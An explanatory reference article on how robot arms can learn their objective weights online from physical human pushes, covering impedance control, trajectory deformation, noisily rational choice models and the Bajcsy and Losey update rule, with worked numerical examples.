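# Learning robot objectives online from physical human corrections

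## What a robot can learn from being pushed

Physical human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with people and robots in direct contact, as when someone steadies, pushes or guides a machine while it works. It includes a family of methods for learning objectives online from physical corrections, in which the robot treats a push as information about what its objective should be and updates that objective before the task is over. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues derived an early version in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) and tried it on a real robot arm. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021).

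Both papers use the example of a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee too high while moving it from a cabinet down to a table. A person sitting nearby sees that the cup would break if it slipped from that height, so they push the arm down towards the table and let go. The arm could then return to its old height, stay low for a moment before rising, or keep the cup low for the rest of the trip. In a variant, the height is fine but the arm tilts the cup, so the person twists the gripper to stop the coffee from spilling. A physical correction, or push for short, is any force that a person applies to a moving robot to change how it does the task, including pulls, twists and nudges.

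Losey and colleagues point out that people differ in how they want a task done, and that the same person may want it done differently from one task or day to the next. A designer at the factory therefore can't know in advance which height will be right. The person at the table, whose hand is already on the arm, has that information.

### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states, one per time step, that takes the arm from start to goal. For a robot arm, a state consists of each joint's angle and turning speed. Both groups used a Kinova JACO2 arm, which has seven joints, so each state is fourteen numbers. The planned trajectory ξ_r is the one the arm is currently set to follow. The arm could move a cup from a cabinet to a table in infinitely many ways, so it needs a way to rank them.

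It ranks them by features. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task, such as the cup's height above the table or its tilt. Losey and colleagues also used distance from the person, distance from a laptop, and the length of the path, and they scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. Adding up a feature's value over all the time steps of a trajectory gives its feature count, and Φ(ξ) is the list of these counts. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much that feature matters and in which direction. The list of weights is θ. The reward of a trajectory is then a weighted sum:

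R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Suppose there are only two features, path length and height, and the trip takes ten time steps. The direct path averages 0.5 for length and 0.6 for height per step, so its feature counts are 5 and 6. Another path drops to table level early and then slides across. Its length count is higher, at 7, but its height count is only 2. Lower is better for both features, so both weights are negative.

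| Weights (length, height) | Reward of direct path (5, 6) | Reward of low path (7, 2) | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.2 | −6.2 | −7.4 | direct |
| −1, −1 | −11 | −9 | low |

Only the weight on height differs between the two rows. The arm switches paths when that weight passes −0.5, where both paths score −8. An arm with the weights in the first row will carry the cup high every time, however good its planner is. To get a different trajectory, someone has to change the weights or override the plan by force.

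The robot cannot observe the person's weights, θ, so it plans the trajectory with the highest reward under an estimate, θ̂. If θ̂ is the first row and θ is the second, the arm plans the direct path and the person pushes it down. The robot's objective is the reward it tries to maximise. With the features fixed, learning the objective means learning θ.

Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues both make the large assumption that a designer has already supplied the relevant features. A weighted sum also cannot express "height matters only over the tiled floor" unless someone adds a feature for exactly that. Some recent work replaces the weighted sum; for example, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, train a nonlinear function to score the robot's behaviour.

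The full reward in the two cup papers also subtracts λ‖u_h‖², a penalty for human effort, where u_h is the force the person applies and λ is a positive constant. Without this penalty, an arm could score well on a trip even if someone held it at the right height all the way to the table, which could take that person as much effort as carrying the cup.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it, which is the reverse of planning from weights to behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the goal as recovering a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, and contrasts this with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring their purpose. One reason to prefer the reward function is that it is "a much more parsimonious description of behavior",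 as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper posed the problem, put it in a passage quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For the cup, two weights replace a long list of joint angles, and the weights still apply if someone moves the table.

Behaviour never determines a single reward. Doubling both weights in the table above leaves every ranking unchanged. Setting both to zero makes all trajectories equally good, so zero weights are consistent with anything a person might do. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a deeper version of this problem, in which many pairings of a reward with a way of acting fit the same behaviour. Someone who carries a cup high may like it high, or may want it low and be clumsy. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, so anyone who infers rewards has to assume something about how people act on what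 they want.

### The noisily rational person

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The standard formula, also called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an option grow exponentially with its reward. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*,

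P(option) = exp(β · reward of that option) / sum of exp(β · reward) over all the options.

If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, the formula gives the better option a probability of e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and the worse one about 0.27. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so options worth 11 and 10 give the same split. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they pick at random, at β = 3 they take the better of these two options about 95 per cent of the time, and as β grows without limit their chance of a mistake approaches zero. When the reward is a weighted sum, doubling β changes the probabilities exactly as doubling every weight would. A robot therefore cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones by watching their choices alone, and most methods fix β in advance.

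The robot can use this formula to infer a person's weights from their choices. Suppose it considers the two rows of the table equally likely, and then sees a person choose the low path over the direct one. A noisily rational person (with β = 1) would make that choice with probability 0.23 under the first row's weights and 0.88 under the second's. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second row rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. The robot still can't be certain, because the person might have chosen the low path by mistake. If the robot had assumed that the person was perfectly rational, the same choice would have ruled out the first row.

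Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It goes back to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula separately, by deriving it from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward, and as little as possible beyond that.

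The exponential formula has a known flaw that is particularly relevant to robot arms. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed people on the web a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to pick a path around it. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A different group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The formula counts these as new options that compete with the left path, so it predicted that only 23 per cent would go left, but 41 per cent did. The second group had only 37 people, but the gap between prediction and observation was statistically significant. Pitis traces failures of this kind to the formula's assumption that the relative appeal of two options does not depend on which other options are available. That is reasonable for distinct options, but the possible paths of an arm form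 a continuum, where every path has others nearly identical to it and some regions contain many more similar paths than others.

Both cup papers still use the exponential formula. Applying it to a push requires knowing what the person was choosing between, but no one gave them a list of options. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the options are all the ways the person could have displaced the arm at that moment. Wang and Fitzgerald make a weaker assumption, that a correction shows the person prefers the corrected motion to the one it replaced. The corrected motion need not be the best one available, or even very good.

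### What "online" means

"Online" means that the robot learns during a task and changes how it does the rest of that task. Most inverse reinforcement learning is offline. The robot collects demonstrations, works out a reward afterwards, and uses it next time. Several older methods did learn from corrections, but Losey and colleagues note that these also improved only the robot's next attempt. Someone who has just pushed a cup down wants it to stay down for the rest of the current task. Bajcsy and colleagues left open whether the new weights should also apply the next time the robot carries a cup.

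Robots could already learn online in a narrower setting called shared autonomy, where a person and a robot jointly steer a motion and the robot can infer the person's goal position from their inputs. Learning weights on arbitrary features is harder, because to judge a set of weights the robot must work out how the whole task would go under them.

The robot has very little time to interpret a push. In both groups' experiments, a complete trip took fifteen seconds, so an arm that needed twenty to interpret a push would finish after the cup was on the table. The person also keeps pushing in the meantime, so at each time step the robot has a new force to interpret and a new motor command to send. Losey and colleagues say the robot must interpret the push within milliseconds to seconds.

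An exact answer takes far longer than that. They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden (here, the person's weights) and the planner must act on indirect observations of it (here, the pushes). They report that on a toy problem with four state dimensions, the solvers of the time could not find an exact solution within one second. An arm with seven joints and three feature weights has seventeen dimensions. Methods that run on real arms therefore keep one best guess at the weights instead of a probability for every possible setting, and plan one trajectory at a time instead of preparing a response to every state the arm might reach.

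### Three readings of a push

All of this assumes that the push tells the robot something about the person's objective, and researchers have not always read it that way.

The oldest approaches treat a push as either a force to absorb or a change to the path. Under impedance control, the arm yields like a spring and then returns to its plan. Trajectory deformation instead bends the nearby part of the plan in the direction of the push.

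A robot can treat a push as evidence about the objective. It then revises its estimate of the objective's weights and replans the rest of the trip with the new weights.

A robot can also treat a push as training data for a policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from its current situation. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), for example, people's corrections define the directions in which a robot may adjust an existing policy, and the robot then learns the adjustment by trial and error.

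## The view that a push is a force to absorb or a change to the path

A robot can respond to a push without a model of why the person pushed. Whether it absorbs the force or changes its path, it follows a formula that the designer fixed in advance, so the same push in the same situation always has the same effect, and the robot can compute that effect many times a second. A robot that learns from pushes also needs a model of why people push and a list of what they might care about. If either is wrong, it may learn the wrong thing and act on it for the rest of the task. A robot that only gives way avoids this error because it doesn't estimate what people want.

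Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, found some support for this in simulation. Their simulated arm moved objects around a kitchen and passed over a hot stove. The simulated person wanted it to stay away from both the stove and their body, but the learning robot could represent only the distance to the stove, so it interpreted every push as a correction to that distance. Learning still did better than a controller that simply let the person steer when the missing feature mattered little, but it did worse when the feature mattered a lot. Being wrong about what prompted each push did much less harm, provided the robot had the right features. In that case, a combined measure of the robot's effort and its errors in following the wanted trajectory was 24.4 per cent as high with learning as with letting the person steer.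 The case for not learning is therefore strongest when the designer doesn't know what people will care about.

### Absorbing the force

Neville Hogan proposed impedance control in 1985, and Losey and colleagues call it the most prevalent approach to physical contact between people and robots. The arm tracks its planned trajectory as though a spring and a damper connected it to the point where it should be at that moment. If q is the arm's actual position, q_r is its planned position, and dots mark rates of change, then a push u_h moves the arm according to

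M(q̈ − q̈_r) + B(q̇ − q̇_r) + K(q − q_r) = u_h.

K is the spring's stiffness, B is the damping, and M is the arm's apparent mass. All three are settings in the controller. Someone who gives the arm a sudden push feels mostly M, because they have to accelerate the arm. While the arm is moving away from its plan, they also feel B, which resists this motion more the faster it is. If they then hold the arm still relative to its plan, the mass and damping terms vanish and they feel only the spring, whose force is K times the displacement.

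If the vertical stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, a person holding the coffee cup 10 centimetres below its planned height must push with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag, for as long as they want it there. When they let go, the right-hand side of the equation becomes zero, the spring pulls the cup back up, and the damper keeps it from bouncing.

A softer spring would make this easier. At 50 newtons per metre, the person needs to push with only 5 newtons, but any other force also moves the arm four times as far. If the controller doesn't allow for a mug that weighs 4 newtons, the soft arm sags by 8 centimetres and the stiff one by 2. Some controllers therefore vary the stiffness during the task. Losey and colleagues describe one that Yanan Li and others built using game theory, which softens the arm when the person pushes harder. It learns how firmly to hold to the plan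 but doesn't change the plan itself.

In 2008, Sami Haddadin and colleagues suggested several simpler ways for a robot arm to react to contact: it can stop, go nearly limp, move in the direction of the force, or retime its trajectory, which means following the same path on a different schedule. Stopping makes sense after a collision, but it leaves the task of delivering the coffee unfinished. A limp arm lets the person put the cup anywhere, but the person has to move it there. Retiming can't lower a cup that is too high, because the path stays the same. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that reactive strategies guarantee a fast response to unexpected forces, even if the arm returns to its old plan afterwards.

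### Changing the next stretch of the path

Earlier controllers that let a push change the plan mostly needed the person to guide the arm the whole way. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted the robot to keep contributing. Their controller adds trajectory deformation to impedance control and bends only the part of the trajectory just ahead.

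The two cup papers use a compact version of this idea. They write the planned trajectory as a list of waypoints, equally spaced in time, and compute the corrected trajectory as

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U.

U is a list with one entry per waypoint. It holds the person's force at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. The positive number μ sets how far a given force moves the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend.

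The formula comes from a trade-off. Let d be the list of displacements, one per waypoint. Moving the pushed waypoint in the direction of the push gives a reward of U · d, and distorting the path gives a penalty of (1/2μ) dᵀAd. The best d maximizes the reward minus the penalty. Setting the gradient of that difference to zero gives Ad = μU, or d = μA⁻¹U.

Take a path with a start, an end and three free waypoints between them, and let A have 2 on its diagonal, −1 beside the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. With μ = 1, a push of one unit on the middle waypoint gives three equations:

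2d₁ − d₂ = 0
−d₁ + 2d₂ − d₃ = 1
−d₂ + 2d₃ = 0

The first and third equations imply that the outer waypoints each move half as far as the middle one. Substituting this into the second equation gives d₂ = 1, so the three waypoints move by 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

Multiplying out dᵀAd for this matrix shows what it penalises:

d₁² + (d₂ − d₁)² + (d₃ − d₂)² + d₃².

Each term compares a waypoint's displacement with its neighbour's. The first and last terms compare the outer waypoints with the start and end, whose displacement is zero because the formula cannot move them, so the endpoints stay fixed and the bend tapers off towards them. With the ordinary Euclidean norm, A is the identity matrix and the penalty is d₁² + d₂² + d₃². Nothing then links a waypoint to its neighbours, and the same push moves the three waypoints by 0, 1 and 0. An arm following that path would jump to the side and back. Under the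 first matrix, the penalty is 2 for the spike and 1 for the smooth bend, although both move the pushed waypoint equally far.

The waypoints are equally spaced in time, so a difference between neighbouring displacements is a change in velocity, and this choice of A is a velocity norm. Losey and colleagues used a velocity norm in their experiments, and Bajcsy and colleagues used an acceleration norm. Losey and O'Malley's 2017 method penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because they wanted the bend to feel natural and human reaching movements tend to have low jerk.

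Their original method differs from the compact formula in two other ways. It assumes that the person will keep pushing with the same force over the whole stretch being bent. The researchers chose this assumption partly because simple predictions had worked better than elaborate ones in earlier experiments. The method also fixes the first two and last two waypoints of the stretch, so that position and velocity match the old plan at each end. The force from the spring and damper depends only on those two quantities, so the person feels no jolt where the old and new plans join. The stretch lasts for a set time τ, after which the arm follows its original plan unless someone pushes again.

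All of this takes little computation. The shape of the bend depends only on the number of waypoints, so the computer can work it out before the task starts. During the task, the computer multiplies that shape by the current force and adds the result to the plan, and small bends accumulate for as long as the person pushes. In one simulation with 5,001 waypoints, a laptop ran the method ten times faster than real time. Bending the future plan cannot destabilise the impedance controller, because the controller's stability doesn't depend on that plan. An accidental bump can still bend the path. Losey and O'Malley recommend filtering out weak or brief forces and rejecting any bend that would take the arm into a known obstacle.

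They tested the method on ten people, who steered a cursor on a screen with the handle of a wrist exoskeleton. The robot moved the cursor around a circle that ran through two obstacles it had no information about, and the person had to push the cursor clear of them. Everyone used impedance control both alone and with deformation, with fifty practice laps before each.

| Measure (average per lap) | Impedance control alone | With deformation |
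|---|---|---|
| Total torque applied by the person | 4.64 | 2.25 |
| Share of the time spent pushing | 57.9% | 20.8% |
| Share of the time touching an obstacle | 0.71% | 1.41% |
| Tracking error away from the obstacles (radians) | 0.016 | 0.027 |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. Losey and O'Malley conclude that deformation saved effort without noticeably reducing accuracy, but ten people are too few to establish the claim about accuracy. Collisions doubled on average, and the rise in tracking error came close to significance (p = 0.073). The task also suited the method, because the original circle was correct except near the obstacles, so people needed a bend that disappears after about a second.

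### Changing the rest of the path at once

Someone who wants the cup low for the whole trip needs a lasting change to the path. The 2019 method aims to provide one at the same speed. It builds on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that chooses motor torques to minimise the sum of squared tracking errors and squared motor effort over a task. In practice, such a controller gives way to a push much as impedance control does. Losey and O'Malley added a rule that also changes the trajectory it tracks.

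The designer first describes the trajectory by a list of parameters, p. The rule assumes that a push points from the planned trajectory towards the one the person wants. Leaving out a term for errors in velocity, it is

change in p = α Jᵀu_h,

where α is the learning rate and J records how far the arm's planned position at this moment would move if each parameter changed. A parameter that strongly affects the current position changes a lot, and one that has no effect on it stays put.

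The result depends on what the designer puts in p. If the parameters are waypoints, a push changes only the waypoint for the current moment, and the method amounts to local deformation. If they describe the path as a whole, a push changes all of it. In one simulation, an arm stirred in a circle, and the parameters included the circle's centre and radius. The horizontal position at time t is then c + r sin t, so J is 1 for the centre c and sin t for the radius r. Suppose α = 0.1 and the person pushes one unit to the right at the rightmost point. That push alone does not show whether the person wants a bigger circle or one further to the right, and the rule raises both c and r by 0.1. The right edge of the circle moves out by 0.2 and the left edge stays where it was. If the person then pushes one unit to the left at the leftmost point, c drops back by 0.1 and r rises by another 0.1, which leaves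 a larger circle with its original centre.

On this task, one update took 0.022 milliseconds, compared with 86.3 milliseconds for a robot that replanned an optimal trajectory after every push. Losey and O'Malley also prove that the combined system stays stable as long as the trajectory varies smoothly with its parameters, because the force a person can apply is limited.

Twelve people then tried the method on a robot with three joints, alongside local deformation and a controller that handed them control whenever they pushed. A screen showed them the correct trajectory, which was far from the robot's initial one in one task and close to it in another. In both tasks, the new method led to less time spent pushing, smoother motion and lower cost than either alternative. In a third task, the robot had the right path but the wrong timing, and the results were mixed. Participants said changing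 the robot's speed was difficult, and neither cost nor time spent pushing was significantly lower with the new method than with the controller that handed over control.

The same people rated how easy each robot was to correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Local deformation scored 1.4, compared with 4.9 for handing over control and 5.1 for the new method. Deformation had halved people's effort in the 2017 result, but it did poorly here probably because both the comparison and the tasks had changed. It was now compared with an arm that gave way completely, and its bends kept fading on tasks where the original trajectory was wrong for long stretches. People also rated the new method as more predictable than deformation (5.8 against 3.7). Although deformation follows a fixed formula that its engineer can predict, someone who has just corrected an arm may not expect it to drift back.

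The global version can represent fewer paths than the local one. A centre and a radius describe only circles, whereas waypoints can describe any path the person wants. The designer therefore has to trade off how much a push affects the rest of the task against the range of shapes the robot can follow.

### Switching between known tasks

Khoramshahi and Billard (2019), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Task-Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use a person's push to switch the robot smoothly from one task to another. They represent each task by a dynamical system, a rule f(x) that gives the arm's desired velocity at every position x. Because this velocity depends on position and not on time, the arm continues from wherever the person leaves it. If it were following a planned trajectory, which fixes where the arm should be at each moment, it would have to catch up after being held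 back.

The robot stores one rule per task and blends them. With two tasks, the desired velocity is b₁f₁ + b₂f₂, where b₁ and b₂ add up to 1 and measure the robot's confidence in each task. When a person moves the arm, the robot compares the arm's actual velocity with the velocity that each task would have produced, and shifts confidence towards the closer match. In the notation of Khoramshahi and Billard, e is the actual velocity minus the desired one, ε sets the speed of adaptation, and

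rate of change of b₁ = ε[(f₁ − f₂) · e + (b₁ − 0.5)(|f₁|² + |f₂|²)].

The first term is the effect of the push. The second drives b₁ further from 0.5, so the robot settles on one task. A push has to overcome the second term to start a switch. Suppose the robot is fully committed to task 2 and the person forces the arm to move exactly as task 1 would. If the two velocities are one unit each and at right angles, the bracket comes to 2 − 1 = 1, and the robot begins to switch. If they are only 45 degrees apart, the bracket comes to about 0.59 − 1 = −0.41, and the robot stays with task 2 even though the person is demonstrating task 1 perfectly. At equal speeds, the angle has to exceed 60 degrees for the robot to begin switching. People can overcome this by exaggerating the motion.

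Khoramshahi and Billard tried the method on a robot arm with four tasks: polishing along a line, polishing in a circle, pressing down on an object, and retreating. Switching between tasks took about a second. The arm worked against the person at first, then began to supply the effort itself once confidence in the new task passed one half. Switching took longer and needed more force with a mobile robot that helped carry heavy objects. Khoramshahi, Laurens and colleagues describe a related method in *From Human Physical Interaction To Online Motion Adaptation Using Parameterized Dynamical Systems*. It adjusts the parameters of a dynamical system to bring the motion it generates closer to the person's.

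Switching tasks changes what the robot does after the person lets go, for as long as the new task lasts. But the person can only choose among behaviours that someone has already programmed. If none of the stored tasks carries the cup low, the person cannot create one by pushing the robot.

### A path without a reason

Every method here that keeps a change after the push stores it as a fact about motion (a bend, a radius or a choice of task). Losey and colleagues object that such a change doesn't carry over to other parts of the same task. Suppose the cup has to pass two obstacles, and the person pushes the arm away from the first. Deformation bends the path around the first obstacle, but the shape of that bend depends on A and the force, not on where the second obstacle is. The arm may therefore pass the second obstacle as closely as it would have without the push. Making the bend permanent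 wouldn't help, because if someone later moved the first obstacle, the arm would still swerve around the place where it used to be.

Sometimes a push at one obstacle should not change how the robot passes the next. If the first obstacle is a lit candle and the second a cushion, the person may not mind the cup passing close to the cushion. With only two obstacles, a second push is also little effort in exchange for never generalising wrongly. The effort grows with every further obstacle the person wants the cup to avoid, because each one needs its own push. To treat the second obstacle like the first, the robot would need a quantity that applies to both, such as distance from the nearest obstacle, and an estimate of how much the person cares about that quantity.

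## The view that a push is evidence about the objective

Bajcsy and colleagues argue that a push is evidence about how much the person cares about each feature. Before the push, the arm was following the trajectory that scored best under its estimated weights, θ̂. The person pushed because they wanted a different trajectory. Their own weights, θ, must therefore rank some trajectories differently, and the direction of the push is a clue to which weights differ.

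This reasoning assumes that the planner found the best trajectory for its current weights and that the person meant to push. Planners for robot arms often improve a trajectory in small steps, so they can stop at one that is better than similar trajectories but not the best overall. A person may then push to correct a bad plan even though the weights are right. People also bump into robots by accident. The 2017 paper argues that physical interaction is informative "because" it is intentional, whereas Losey and colleagues make the weaker claim that it is informative "when" it is intentional. Their algorithm doesn't check for intent, so an accidental knock can change the weights just as a deliberate push does.

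### The problem the robot would ideally solve

Both papers start from a partially observable decision problem in which the robot can measure the arm's state x but not the person's weights θ, which stay fixed during the task. The robot's motor torques u_r and the person's force u_h together move the arm. The robot keeps a belief b(θ), a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each push.

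The push is an unusual observation because it also moves the arm and lowers the reward through the penalty for human effort. An exact solution would account for these effects and anticipate future pushes. It would also sometimes move the arm just to learn something, for example by lowering the cup slightly near the start of the trip to see whether the person objects. Losey and colleagues note that a cooperative game between person and robot would be even more general.

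To learn from a push, the robot needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each force under each possible θ. If every force is equally likely whatever the person wants, Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged. This is how the framework represents the view that a push is a mere disturbance, and a robot that never updates its weights is simply running impedance control. Both papers instead assume that the person is noisily rational:

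P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ) / ∫ exp Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ) dũ.

Q is the total reward from taking the combined action now and then behaving optimally under θ for the rest of the task. The integral covers every force ũ the person could have applied.

This model makes the odd assumption that a person who pushes expects the robot to know θ from the next time step onwards. Someone who expected that would have little reason to push, because the robot would put the cup at the right height by itself a fraction of a second later. The person at the table pushes hard because they don't expect the robot to correct itself.

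### Separating learning from acting

An exact solution is too slow for a real arm, so both papers simplify the problem. The first simplification, called QMDP, is to choose each action as if θ will become fully known at the next time step. The value of an action is then an average over the current belief:

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r; θ) dθ.

The problem splits into two smaller ones that the robot solves separately, updating its belief after a push and choosing the action with the highest average value. As a result, the robot doesn't deliberately gather information, because it acts as though it will soon learn the true objective without any effort. It also doesn't plan for future pushes, which Losey and colleagues consider an advantage because a robot shouldn't count on someone to move it.

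Next, the robot replaces its belief with the single most probable setting of the weights, θ̂. Because the reward is linear in the weights, the expected reward of a fixed trajectory equals its reward under the average weights. A robot that only has to choose a trajectory therefore needs just the average, not the full belief.

However, the most probable weights can differ from the average. In the first table in this reference, the arm should switch from the direct path to the low one once the weight on height falls below −0.5. Suppose the robot assigns 51 per cent probability to a weight of −0.2 and 49 per cent to −1. The most probable weight, −0.2, favours the direct path. But the average is about −0.59, and the low path has the higher expected reward, at −8.18 compared with −8.55. A robot that keeps only the most probable weight makes the wrong choice here and discards the information about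 how close the decision was.

### Working with whole trajectories

To save time, the robot plans a single trajectory from start to goal,

ξ_r = the trajectory ξ that maximises θ̂ · Φ(ξ),

and follows it under impedance control. If someone pushes the arm away, the spring and damper pull it back towards the plan, whether or not that is the best thing to do from its new position. This version also requires features that depend only on the arm's state, so it can't directly represent a preference about motor torque.

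Learning needs a shortcut too. The observation model requires Q for every candidate θ, and computing each Q means solving a planning problem. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by converting the push into a corrected trajectory, ξ_h, with the deformation formula from the previous section. They then treat the person as having chosen that trajectory:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(R(ξ; θ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ.

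A trajectory's reward is a sum over its time steps, so it is much easier to compute than Q. The squared distance between the two trajectories is a proxy for the person's effort, because a stronger push bends the trajectory more.

The person only applied a force at one moment, though, and a formula computed the rest of ξ_h. Someone who pushes the cup down may want it low for the whole trip, but ξ_h dips near the push and then returns to the old plan, ξ_r. It also bends the part of the path that the arm has already travelled. The robot can learn from ξ_h as long as ξ_h is better than ξ_r in the ways that matter to the person, even if it isn't the trajectory they had in mind.

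The choice of deformation also affects how much the robot learns from a push. Suppose the path has nine free waypoints between its fixed ends, and the deformation uses the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 beside it. With μ = 1, one unit of downward force at the middle waypoint lowers the waypoints by a total of 12.5 units. The same force at the first waypoint lowers them by only 4.5, because the deformation must return to zero at the nearby endpoint. If height is the feature, the robot learns about a third as much from the early push as from the later one, although the person may care about height equally in both cases.

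Preferences about timing are harder to infer from a push. If the path is right but the arm is moving too fast, bending the path in the direction of the push may not represent what the person wants. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that learning these preferences would require either another way to infer the intended trajectory or a return to working with policies.

### From the corrected trajectory to new weights

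One obstacle remains. The integral in the last formula covers every possible trajectory, and its value depends on θ. Both papers approximate it with Laplace's method, which replaces the function inside an integral with a bell curve that matches it near one point. They choose the robot's own trajectory, ξ_r, as that point and arrive at

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).

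The robot now only has to compare two trajectories. Weights become more plausible the more they favour the corrected trajectory over the planned one.

The robot also needs a prior, a probability for each setting of the weights before any pushes. The papers use a normal distribution centred on the initial estimate θ̂⁰, with variance α. They assume that pushes are independent of each other once θ is given, so the robot can multiply their probabilities together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the effort penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. After pushes numbered 0 to t, the most probable weights are those that maximise

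Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − (1/2α)‖θ − θ̂⁰‖²,

where the sum runs over the pushes. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Σ (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − (1/α)(θ − θ̂⁰) = 0.

The solution is the initial estimate plus α times the sum of all the feature differences. Each new push adds one more difference to that sum, so the robot doesn't need to store the old ones. It can update its current estimate with

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).

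This all-at-once update raises the weight of every feature that increased along the corrected trajectory and lowers the weight of every feature that decreased. The variance of the prior is the learning rate, so a robot that starts out less sure of its weights changes them more after each push.

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, with counts scaled to run from 0 to 1. More is better for both. Its initial weights are (0, 0.5), so it cares only about keeping the cup upright. The planned trajectory has feature counts of (0.30, 0.90). The person pushes the cup down and tilts it slightly in the process, and the corrected trajectory has counts of (0.50, 0.80). The feature difference is (0.20, −0.10). With α = 0.5, the new weights are

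(0, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.20, −0.10) = (0.10, 0.45).

The arm now gives some weight to being close to the table. It also gives less weight to keeping the cup upright, even if the person tilted the cup by accident.

After one push, the robot may still rate the original trajectory above the corrected one. The next table shows what happens if the same feature difference occurs several times while both trajectories stay fixed.

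| Updates | Weights (closeness, uprightness) | Reward of planned trajectory | Reward of corrected trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.50) | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 1 | (0.10, 0.45) | 0.435 | 0.410 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| 3 | (0.30, 0.35) | 0.405 | 0.430 |

Each update improves the corrected trajectory's score relative to the original by 0.025, which is α times the squared length of the feature difference. A real arm wouldn't need a third update to change its path, because it searches all available trajectories after each update. One a little lower than the original may already score best under the weights (0.10, 0.45).

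### Why the arm replans from the start

After updating its weights, the robot plans a new trajectory and begins to follow it. Losey and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated point that must pass two obstacles. A push moves it away from the first obstacle, the weight on distance from obstacles rises, and the new plan passes farther from both. The robot uses the bend that the push made in its trajectory only to work out which features changed, and it plans the new trajectory from the updated weights.

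In a 2018 article for a general audience, Bajcsy and colleagues describe the robot as replanning from the arm's current position. This is the obvious choice, since the arm can't change the part of the trip it has already completed. But in their implementation for the later paper, Losey and colleagues always replan from the original start to the goal, even though this takes extra computation.

The methods avoid repeatedly replanning from the arm's current position so that the person can tell by touch whether the robot has learned anything. With such replanning, the arm would never be away from its plan and the spring would never pull back.

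In the earlier impedance control example, the person felt 20 newtons of resistance while holding the cup 10 centimetres below its planned height. If the robot lowers its plan by 6 centimetres at that point, the resistance drops to 8 newtons. When the planned height reaches the person's hand, the resistance disappears and they know they can let go. Replanning from the start lets the person feel the arm's current plan through the same contact they are using to correct it.

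### What the approximation leaves out

Laplace's method turned a difficult integral into a single subtraction. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, apply the same method to learning from demonstrations and obtain two terms that are missing here. One depends on the reward's slope at the trajectory where they make the approximation, and the other depends on the reward's curvature there, meaning how sharply the reward falls away on either side.

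Under the robot's current estimate θ̂, the slope of the objective is zero at the planned trajectory, provided the planner has found at least a local optimum and no constraint rules out a better trajectory nearby. Under any other θ, the slope at that same trajectory is usually not zero. The robot is comparing different values of θ, so it generally can't ignore the slope for all of them.

Suppose, for example, that the robot initially gives closeness to the table a weight of zero, while the person gives it a weight of θ and can lower the cup by any distance d. Lowering it gains them θd in reward but takes d² of effort, so their best distance is θ/2. If they lower the cup by 0.2, the best explanation is a weight of 0.4, since someone with a weight of 4 would have pushed much further.

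The approximate formula loses this information. It scores each possible weight by 0.2θ, apart from a constant, so a weight of 4 scores higher than 0.4, and 400 scores higher still. Only the prior keeps the estimate finite. With a prior centred on zero and α = 0.5, the exact calculation gives a new weight of 0.08 and the approximate formula gives 0.10. If the person makes the same push ten times and the robot doesn't replan in between, the exact calculation gives 0.29 and the approximate formula gives 1.0. The whole difference comes from the missing slope term, −θ²/4 for each push.

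The error is small if the robot updates the weights in small steps, because the slope term is flat at the current estimate and matters only as the weights move away from it. With α = 0.05, a single push gives 0.0098 exactly and 0.010 under the approximation. The curvature term can matter even for small steps if different weights make the peak sharper or broader. Levine and Koltun's method favours weights that put a steep peak near the demonstrated behaviour, and the simple update leaves out this preference.

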